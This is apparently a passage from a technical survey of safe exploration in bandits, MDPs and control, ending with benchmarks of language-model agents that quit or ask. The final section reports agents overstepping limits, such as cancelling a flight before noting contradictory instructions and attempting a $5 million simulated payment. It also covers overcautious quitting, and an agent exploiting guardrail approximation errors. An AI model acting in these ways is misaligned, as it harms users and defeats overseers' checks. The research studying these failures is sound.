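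### Why the worst loss must be limited

Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can set the lower bound of an untried action to 0, and one trial reduces the budget by at most 0.45. If an action could earn −1,000 instead, the learner would need about 20,000 default rounds to build up the budget for one trial. With no lower limit on rewards, no budget is large enough, and the learner takes the default forever.

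Mixing fails in the same way, because the largest permitted weight is the slack divided by the gap between c₀ and the worst plausible cost. As that cost grows without limit, the weight approaches zero.

A second reason a budget can't work in Liaw and Plaut's model, where losses have no limit, is that abstaining earns 0. Each round of abstaining adds a · 0 = 0 to the budget, so the learner could never accumulate enough to cover even a small possible loss from an experiment.

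### Damage that a budget cannot cover

A budget can be the wrong rule even when it limits harm. If a reward of 0 stands for a patient's death, the constraint in the first example allows 11 trials of a treatment that always kills, once 100 patients have had the usual treatment. The benefit to those 100 patients does not compensate the 11 who died. A budget, like Liaw and Plaut's model, suits financial losses better than deaths.

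A limit on average cost in every round does not solve this problem if the harm is rare and extreme. Suppose a death costs 1, any other result costs 0, and the limit is 0.05. A treatment that kills 5% of patients meets the limit in every round, but giving it to 1,000 patients would cause 50 deaths on average. Designers could lower the limit to one in a million, but the safe action would then have a slack of at most one in a million, and the learner could hardly experiment.

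A per-round limit can also fail to prevent harm that builds up. Each dose of a toxic drug may be acceptable by itself while the total permanently damages the patient's kidneys. A limit on the total dose could prevent this, but only if the designers know that the harm builds up.

Finally, a budget works only if the default keeps earning as before. If an experiment destroys a factory's only machine, the default earns nothing afterwards. A learner with a budget of 5 would then break its constraint in the twelfth round after the accident and could not earn the money back.

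## Actions that lead to states with no way back

Bandit models cannot represent damage such as the loss of a factory's only machine, because the learner has the same actions available in every round, whatever it did before.

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model actions that can't be undone, because each action affects which state comes next and each state has its own set of actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trap state is one from which no policy leads safely back to where the learner started.

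### A harmless step into a trap

Suppose a rover moves between four places. Each has a safety value, and a value below 0 means damage. Neighbouring places in the table are 1 unit apart, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

| State | Safety value | Where the rover can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.8 | Base, Plain |
| Plain | 1.5 | Base, Hollow |
| Hollow | 0.8 | Ravine |
| Ravine | −0.2 | Ravine |

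From Plain, the rover can calculate that Hollow's value is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so SafeOpt's rule would certify Hollow as safe. The rover would indeed take no damage there, but the slope is too steep to climb back up, and the only other way out leads into Ravine. A tighter confidence bound on Hollow's value would not help, because the danger comes from the moves available there.

### Requiring a way home

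Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with skiing into a valley that has no lift. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if a learner recalled at a random time could still get home with probability at least δ. Three simpler definitions fail:

- **A list of safe states.** A policy may be safe if it passes through a risky state once and unsafe if it keeps going back, so safety belongs to policies.
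- **Some way home in every plausible model.** Suppose the way back is to the left in one model and upwards in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home certainly exists, but the learner does not know which it is. One return policy has to work across the models.
- **A way home in the average model.** Suppose a climb always succeeds in one model and never in another, and the two are equally likely. In the average model each attempt succeeds half the time, so a learner that keeps trying is sure to get out. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

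Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In their terrain problems, a move that succeeds with probability p incurs a penalty of 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.95, the penalty is 0.095, nearly twice the actual 0.05 chance of failure, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be.

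A simulated rover explored a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. Its score was the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the condition to the average model did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Caution therefore increased exploration here, but a safety level of 0.70 still accepts a 30% chance of losing the rover. The results also come from a single area.

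### The set recursion of SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the return condition with SafeOpt's growing safe set. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads but does not know the safety value r(s) of each state s. Given a set S of states that are already safe, it uses three larger sets:

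- Safe(S) is S plus every state s for which some s′ in S satisfies r(s′) − ε − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
- Reach(S) is S plus every state that one action from S leads to.
- Return(A, S) is S plus every state in A from which a path inside A leads to S.

As in SafeOpt, h is the safety threshold and ε is the measurement accuracy. The learner may expand S to

R(S) = Safe(S) ∩ Reach(S) ∩ Return(Safe(S), S).

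The algorithm applies R repeatedly until the set stops growing. In practice r(s′) is unknown, so it uses the lower confidence bound at s′ in place of r(s′) − ε.

With exact measurements, the four-state example takes two rounds. Starting from Base, the rover can certify Plain, reach it in one move and return from it, so the set becomes Base and Plain. In the second round, the rover can certify and reach Hollow, but Hollow's only exit leads to Ravine, which lies outside Safe(S). Hollow therefore fails the return condition, and the set stops growing.

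The condition can also exclude harmless states. If Ravine were safe and led back to Base, the rover could travel in a loop. But it would have to certify Ravine before entering Hollow, and it can't do that from Plain, because Ravine is 2 away and the rover can certify only states within a distance of 1.5.

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP measures the most uncertain state that might expand the safe set, and it takes the shortest safe path there. With high probability, it never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it can safely reach, up to a tolerance of ε. It explores all of these states whether or not a task needs them, and GoOSE was designed to avoid this waste.

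Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable part in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A version with the safety threshold but no return condition soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the threshold took an unsafe action at the crater's edge. As in many SafeOpt experiments, they used a far smaller confidence multiplier than the theorem requires and had to tune the kernel settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

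### When the learner does not know where its actions lead

SafeMDP can check for a way back because it has a correct map of the moves. If the dynamics are unknown too, the learner has to predict where each action leads. It can fit a Gaussian process to the transitions it has observed and keep every model f that satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

for each state variable and every state-action pair z. The mean μ, standard deviation σ and multiplier β have the same roles as in the bounds on reward. The learner accepts a plan only if the plan is safe in every remaining model.

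Errors in these predictions build up. If a model is wrong by at most e per step and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the predicted and actual states can differ after k steps by

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the difference can reach 1.87 after 20 steps. A plan that is safe in all plausible models therefore has to be short, stay well away from danger, or be postponed until the learner has better data.

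*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the return condition to this setting. The learner starts in a known safe set, and every plan must end in that set under all plausible models. Among the plans that meet this condition, the learner picks one that would visit a highly uncertain state under at least one model. It then collects data at that state if the system follows the model's prediction, and otherwise learns from the difference between the prediction and the result.

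The learner does not have to complete the return. After collecting enough new data, it plans again from its current state, as long as the new plan also ends in the safe set. Prajapat and colleagues prove that with high probability their algorithm, SageDynX, stays safe throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, without resetting the system. As with SafeOpt, "optimal" means the best the learner can reach by a continuous series of safe changes.

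The guarantee requires bounded noise, and the designers must know a limit on the RKHS norm of the dynamics in advance. They also need a controller that keeps the system inside the safe set under every plausible model, and the learner must be able to steer between any two states in that set. For a drone, the safe set could be a region where it is already known to hover reliably.

### Replacing infinitely many models with samples

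A computer cannot check a plan against infinitely many models one by one, so a common shortcut is to assume the worst error at each step separately. This is too pessimistic because the real system follows one fixed function and does not switch to a new worst case at every step.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, sample complete functions from the Gaussian process. They calculate how many samples are needed for at least one to be within a chosen distance of the true dynamics everywhere, with high probability. The learner then adds a safety margin to cover that distance. The true dynamics need not be a random draw from the model, as long as their RKHS norm is below a known limit.

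*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning algorithm, SBSRL, on this result. The algorithm runs in episodes of T steps, and someone resets the system after each episode. Each step has a cost, such as the damage from a collision, and the expected total cost of every episode must not exceed a limit D.

The theory assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the designers have a rough model of the system, with a known bound B on the RKHS norm of that model's error. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that this prior knowledge allows.

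SBSRL then works as follows:

1. It draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts.
2. Before each episode, it clips every function to the current confidence band. If the band contains the true dynamics, clipping can only move a function closer to them.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model, subject to two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be at most D minus a margin in all M functions, and the policy must pass through enough uncertainty to be informative.
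4. It runs the policy for one episode and updates the Gaussian process.
5. When no policy meets both conditions, it drops the requirement to be informative and returns the best policy that meets the cost condition.

The safety proof relies on one of the M functions being, with high probability, within a distance c of the true dynamics. The margin covers any difference in expected cost that this distance can cause, so a policy that passes the test in that function is safe under the true dynamics, even though nobody knows which function it is.

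Earlier methods often add a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, and designers have to tune the bonus's size. In SBSRL, the requirement in step 3 changes nothing if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. The requirement also provides a stopping rule, which applies once no safe policy is informative. At that point the models nearly agree about all safe policies, and Vignola and colleagues prove that the returned policy is close to the best reachable one.

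### How SBSRL performed

The first experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. With 30 sampled models, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked costs only in the mean model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

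For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions. They used five networks to drive a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, and each input to the networks contained 45 numbers, including past measurements to allow for delays.

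Engineers first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the networks on them. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The kinetic energy it lost in collisions was limited to 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the original policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average of the networks' estimates of energy loss lost more energy in collisions.

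SBSRL's limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, so, like the other limits on average cost described earlier, it does not rule out rare disasters. The method also does not require that the car be able to return, because a person puts it back at the start. It handles unknown dynamics but not traps that last beyond the episode.

### What samples and neural networks weaken

The safety theorem needs far more than 30 samples. With n state variables and a permitted failure probability d for the sampling step, the required number is about

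M = ln(1/d) × exp(n(B²/2 + φ)),

where φ grows as the required distance c shrinks. For n = 4, B = 2 and d = 5%, M would be about 8,900 even if φ were 0. It is well above 0 for any useful accuracy. For a common kernel with one state variable and one control, reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound on φ about eight times as large.

The margin makes high accuracy necessary. It is c√n T² times the largest cost per step, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 200,000c. The total cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, and keeping the margin down to 1 requires a c of about 0.000005. Designers who use 30 samples are therefore relying on experiments, much like those who set SafeOpt's multiplier to 2.

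The main simulations also departed from the theory by drawing each transition separately, which is faster but does not produce one consistent function. In a comparison using the same planner, neither this shortcut nor the method in the proof led to any violations. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, had small violations on the cart and pole. All the versions discouraged violations with a penalty in the planner's score, so they did not strictly enforce even the sampled constraints.

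Vignola and colleagues say that the theorem no longer applies with neural networks. Nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the spread of the networks' predictions, or that any one network is close to them. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake in a situation the data do not cover, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty. SBSRL still stayed within its limits in simulated tests, which included a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. This is good evidence that it will stay within them on similar tasks where the learner starts with suitable data.

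### When no action can be certified

A learner may find that none of its actions passes the safety test. If it has no backup controller and no mentor to steer it away from traps, it has to act anyway. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fast enough learner can gather the missing evidence before any harm occurs.

The designers supply a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An action is acceptable if it does not make this function fall too quickly, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks towards the edge. The learner computes confidence bounds on the function's rate of change under each action. If the lower bound is acceptable for any actions, the learner takes the closest of these to what the task calls for. If not, it briefly takes the action with the highest upper bound, measures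 the result and checks again.

This optimism is reasonable because the theory assumes that an acceptable action exists in every state, with some margin to spare. In effect, the designers assume that the safe region contains no traps, and the learner only has to find the way out in time. Capone and colleagues prove that it does so with high probability if it measures often enough. (Their theorem prints the condition on the time between measurements the wrong way round, but their explanation makes clear that it must be short.)

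"Often enough" can be extremely demanding. For example, the learner may need about 173,000 measurements, less than a microsecond apart, when there is one state variable, the margin and noise level are both 0.1, the confidence multiplier is 5, the information gain is 10 and all the limits on speed and slope are 1. The paper's simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter stayed safe without any prior data, so the formula probably overstates what typical systems need.

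### A case where safety adds little regret

None of these results says how much reward a safe learner gives up while it learns. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, answer this for a very simple system, such as the temperature of a room:

next state = a × state + b × control + noise.

The expected next state is a × state + b × control, and the learner does not know a or b. It must keep this expected state between two limits, though noise can still push the actual state outside them. Its penalty grows with the square of the state and the square of the control. The learner knows a range for a and b, the distribution of the noise, and a controller that is safe enough to start exploring with.

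Schiffer and Janson prove that total regret over T steps is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and that with high probability the learner never breaks the constraint. Earlier results for safe control of this kind had regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because even learners without safety limits cannot.

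The benchmark for regret is the best "truncated" linear controller. This controller sets the control to −K × state, unless that would take the expected next state past a limit, in which case it chooses the control that makes the expected next state equal to the limit. For example, suppose a = b = 1, K = 0.5 and the upper limit is 2. At a state of 6, a control of −3 would give an expected next state of 6 − 3 = 3, so the controller uses −4 instead to bring it down to 2.

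The learner explores for about √T steps, which gives estimates of a and b with an error of about T^(−1/4). The proof then divides into two cases:

- **The noise is small compared with the limits.** The learner uses the best controller for a system without limits and corrects it when necessary. It needs corrections in a share of about T^(−1/4) of the steps, and each adds a cost of about T^(−1/4). Over T steps, this comes to √T.
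- **The noise is large.** The safety limits then affect the control in a constant share of the steps, and this speeds up learning. Under a purely linear controller, the control is always the same multiple of the state, so the data reveal only the combination a − bK. Each safety correction breaks this pattern and helps the learner tell a and b apart. Its error after t steps falls to about 1/√t, which again gives a total regret of order √T.

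In the large-noise case, following the safety rule produces the varied data that a learner would otherwise have to create by experimenting. The result depends on the system having no traps. This system has none because b is not zero and the control can always push the state back towards the middle. The result also covers only one state variable, whereas the earlier T^(2/3) results allow several.

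## Asking a person about unfamiliar cases

A learner that might fall into a trap can ask a mentor instead of trying a dangerous action itself. For example, a surgeon supervising a surgical robot can take over an unusual operation. The mentor's time is limited, so the learner has to choose which cases to ask about.

### Why the total risk must go to zero

Plaut and colleagues give each round a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the whole run and the learner has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03.

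Suppose the mentor runs no risk of catastrophe and the learner runs a risk of 0.0001 in each of 10,000 rounds. The average loss per round is tiny, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the learner would have to reduce its risk to about one in a million per round.

Sublinear regret can still allow many catastrophes, as in the earlier example of 100 fatal accidents in 10,000 trips. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, where total regret goes to zero as the time horizon T grows.

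With a perfect mentor, the total risk cannot shrink during a run, because each round can only add to it. The total is smaller when the planned run length T is larger, because the learner knows T and is more careful from the start. The trusted-region learner is less careful when T is large, because its region grows with T.

The learner never observes the payoffs, just as people in reality see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers, so it behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, and the guarantee covers every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

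### When the learner asks

The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as good in a similar case. If m(x) is the mentor's action in case x and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Local generalisation compares the action the mentor would take in a case with the action the mentor takes in a neighbouring case, when both are applied to the first case, whereas a Lipschitz condition compares a single action across two cases.

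The learner runs a default learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and would do well if no mistake were catastrophic. The version in the follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues works as follows in each round:

1. The default algorithm proposes an action for the current case.
2. The learner looks through the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
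3. If that case is further away than a threshold ε, or if there is no such case, the learner asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The proposed action has to match the mentor's because the mentor's answer is evidence only about the action the mentor took. If the mentor braked in a nearly identical traffic scene but the default algorithm proposes accelerating, the current scene does not count as familiar.

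The learner also asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, to train the default algorithm. That algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and chooses actions in proportion to the weights. After each random question, it finds the policies that would have answered differently from the mentor, cuts their weights to about 37% of their previous values, and then rescales all the weights.

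The learner needs exact distances between cases, though it does not need to know L. Plaut and colleagues compare having these distances to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has yet built.

### How often it asks and how much risk remains

In the follow-up paper, the threshold for n-dimensional cases is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). With this threshold, the total extra risk over all rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives these rates for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

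| | n = 1 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total extra risk | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Questions | 32,000 (3% of rounds) | 316,000 (32% of rounds) |
| Increase in T that halves the extra risk | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The risk rate is the number of mistakes multiplied by the risk each one adds. With n = 1, the default algorithm makes about 32 mistakes in a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake happens within 0.001 of a case where the mentor took the same action, so by local generalisation it adds at most 0.001 × L to the risk. If L = 1, the total is at most about 0.03.

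The 0.03 figure omits a factor of ln T in the bound. For a million rounds this factor is about 14, which raises the bound to about 0.4 in one dimension and above 1 in five, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a five-dimensional run of that length.

The number of questions also depends on how widely the cases are spread. Covering a five-dimensional space of width 1 to within 0.1 takes roughly 100,000 questions for each action, and doubling the width multiplies this by 32.

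The algorithm in the first paper uses a stricter threshold. For n = 1 and a million rounds, its rates give 100,000 questions and an extra risk of 0.01, so it asks three times as often and has about a third of the extra risk.

### Learners that ask too rarely

Plaut and colleagues also prove that without a further assumption about the mentor, no learner can both ask rarely and stay safe. If the number of questions is sublinear in T, worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

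The proof divides the cases, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in another. The risk is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as fast as L allows.

Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The learner can ask about at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in at least about 900,000 rounds, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of getting through all 450,000 mistakes is about 1 in 77,000.

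This mentor is hard to learn from because the correct actions follow no pattern. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension. When there are two possible actions, it is the size of the largest set of cases for which policies in the class can produce every possible assignment of actions to cases. The class of rules "treat the patient if the reading is above some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule treats a patient with a lower reading but not one with a higher reading.

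The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and cases that are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of cases is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. If an adversary can choose each case exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The cut-off rules, though simple, do not meet this condition.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

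A learner with a task must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In the follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues consider environments with trap states and no resets, where the learner should earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same starting point. They prove that the same algorithm has sublinear regret and asks a sublinear number of questions.

The proof treats a shift in the probabilities of the next state as if it were a risk of catastrophe. When the learner copies the mentor's action from a neighbouring state, it changes those probabilities by at most L times the distance between the two states. The earlier theorem shows that the total of these changes over the run, δ, is subconstant. In any round, the learner's chance of being in a given group of states differs from the mentor's by at most δ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states reduces reward by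 at most δ per round, or Tδ over T rounds. Choosing worse actions in those states adds a smaller term.

With n = 1 and a million rounds, δ is about 0.03 and the total regret is about 32,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. A 3% chance of falling into a trap in the first round and earning nothing afterwards would cause about the same expected loss. Sublinear regret is therefore compatible with some risk of a trap, but that risk goes to zero as T grows.

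According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier work proved sublinear regret for environments with traps and infinitely many states. The infinite case matters because a learner in the real world rarely meets exactly the same state twice. If there were finitely many states, a learner with enough time could ask about every one.

The mentor in this theorem follows one fixed policy and answers whenever the learner asks. The policy does not have to be optimal, but the guarantee is only relative to that policy, so a learner with a reckless mentor may become almost as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can act as a safe mentor for an application, it may be better not to build that application.

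### Preparing for the worst plausible model

A learner can also decide when to ask by considering several possible models of its environment, without measuring distances between cases. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that starts with a probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. The agent takes the most probable models until together they cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It calculates the reward each policy would earn in each of these models, and prefers the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

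This pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs a mentor. In each round, the agent samples one model of the environment and one of the mentor according to their posterior probabilities. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's predicted performance in the sampled environment exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

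Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. Unlike the learner of Plaut and colleagues, this agent observes rewards, so it can outperform its mentor. But these results cover only the long run and don't include a bound on how long the agent needs.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent's list of models includes one that matches the true environment exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can count against this model more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any policy that causes the event immediately has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or leaves the decision to the mentor. The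 probability that it never causes the event for the first time itself is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true environment and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w.

The theorem covers disasters that the designers never thought of and could not define, but β must be very close to 1. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. The proof does not depend on the event being bad, so the same β also stops the agent from causing harmless new events that are equally simple.

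The agent also requires far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter make almost no assumptions about the environment, so the list may have to include every model that a computer could run within some limit on time or memory. Updating all their probabilities and finding the best policy for the worst of them is feasible only for very simple lists.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a set level. It regularly picks one of the rest at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the policy's next action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

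The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe, though the advisor may usually act poorly. The agent can still approach the best possible reward, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's level of reward.

For an agent that plans about H rounds ahead, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). With H = 1,000,000, the bounds are about 32,000 in lost reward and 32 delegations, leaving out other factors. But both bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, which is very few for a complicated environment, the bounds are 1,000 times as large, and the regret bound is uninformative unless H is above a trillion.

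### Blocking actions by their probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses plausible models to check actions that another system proposes. The check, called a guardrail, computes an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a chosen limit.

The guardrail ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm in any of the models it keeps. An average over all the models would not give an upper bound, because the true model may be one of the few that predict harm. If α is less than d times the initial probability of the true model, the bound holds in every round with probability at least 1 − d.

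Suppose four models have equal initial probabilities. For d = 5%, α must be below 0.0125, so let it be 0.01. The table gives made-up values for one proposed action after some data have arrived.

| Model | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 15% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 4.5% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 90% | No |

The average probability of harm is 2%, but the bound is 30%. With a limit of 10%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, but this one uses the bound and would reject it.

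Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule for data that are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that model, picks the model with the largest product, and uses that model's probability of harm as the bound. The bound is valid once there are enough data, but the theorem gives no threshold.

Both rules were tested on a bandit with ten actions that "explodes" if a reward is too high, so earning more is also more dangerous. There were 10,000 episodes of up to 25 rounds each. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The test had 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally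 likely at first, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only when α is below 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk over many actions. Bengio and colleagues note that taking 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

The bound is hard to compute. As in Cohen and Hutter's method, the guardrail needs the posterior probabilities of a huge number of models, and for every proposed action it must also search for the plausible model that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps. The networks' errors could then make the bound too low, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to limit the number of useful actions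 that an overcautious guardrail rejects.

### Language-model agents that can quit or ask

Many current agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as email or banking programs. Developers can tell these agents to stop or ask a person when they are unsure, but the agents then rely on their own judgement of what is uncertain. They do not compute a certified bound on harm, and none of the theorems above applies to them, so their reliability can only be measured empirically.

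Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank transfers, medical records and door locks. The instructions were well-meant but left out something important. Each model was tested with three prompts: a standard one, one that mentioned the option to quit, and one that required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. The last prompt resembles the strict rule for confidence bounds, under which a learner acts only when it has established that the action is safe. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

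Mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 on average, and requiring the agent to quit raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Individual models reacted very differently to the requirement:

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, required to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
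| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, partly because most of the open-weight models rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, it fell by about 0.10. The tasks were also designed to be risky, so the test does not measure how often these agents would quit ordinary tasks for no good reason.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair fully right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and refused or asked about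 59% of the others.

The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. When problems emerged during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a simulated payment of $5 million, which failed only because the account held too little money.

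More capable models don't always hold back more reliably. In the Claude and Gemini families, newer models held back correctly more often, but in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more tasks and held back less reliably. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask the right questions. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about a missing detail. With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models tested. It asked for 61% of the missing details, and 54% of its questions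 were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask.

Training can improve how a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and covering the missing details. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when an agent should ask, similar to Kosoy's check across hypotheses. The agent should act if one acceptable action suits every preference the user might have. If each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If the request cannot be met at all, it should suggest the smallest permitted change to the constraints. In tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, agents sometimes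 recognised that they were uncertain but still chose the wrong step. Even when they chose the right one, the resulting action, question or suggestion was not always usable.
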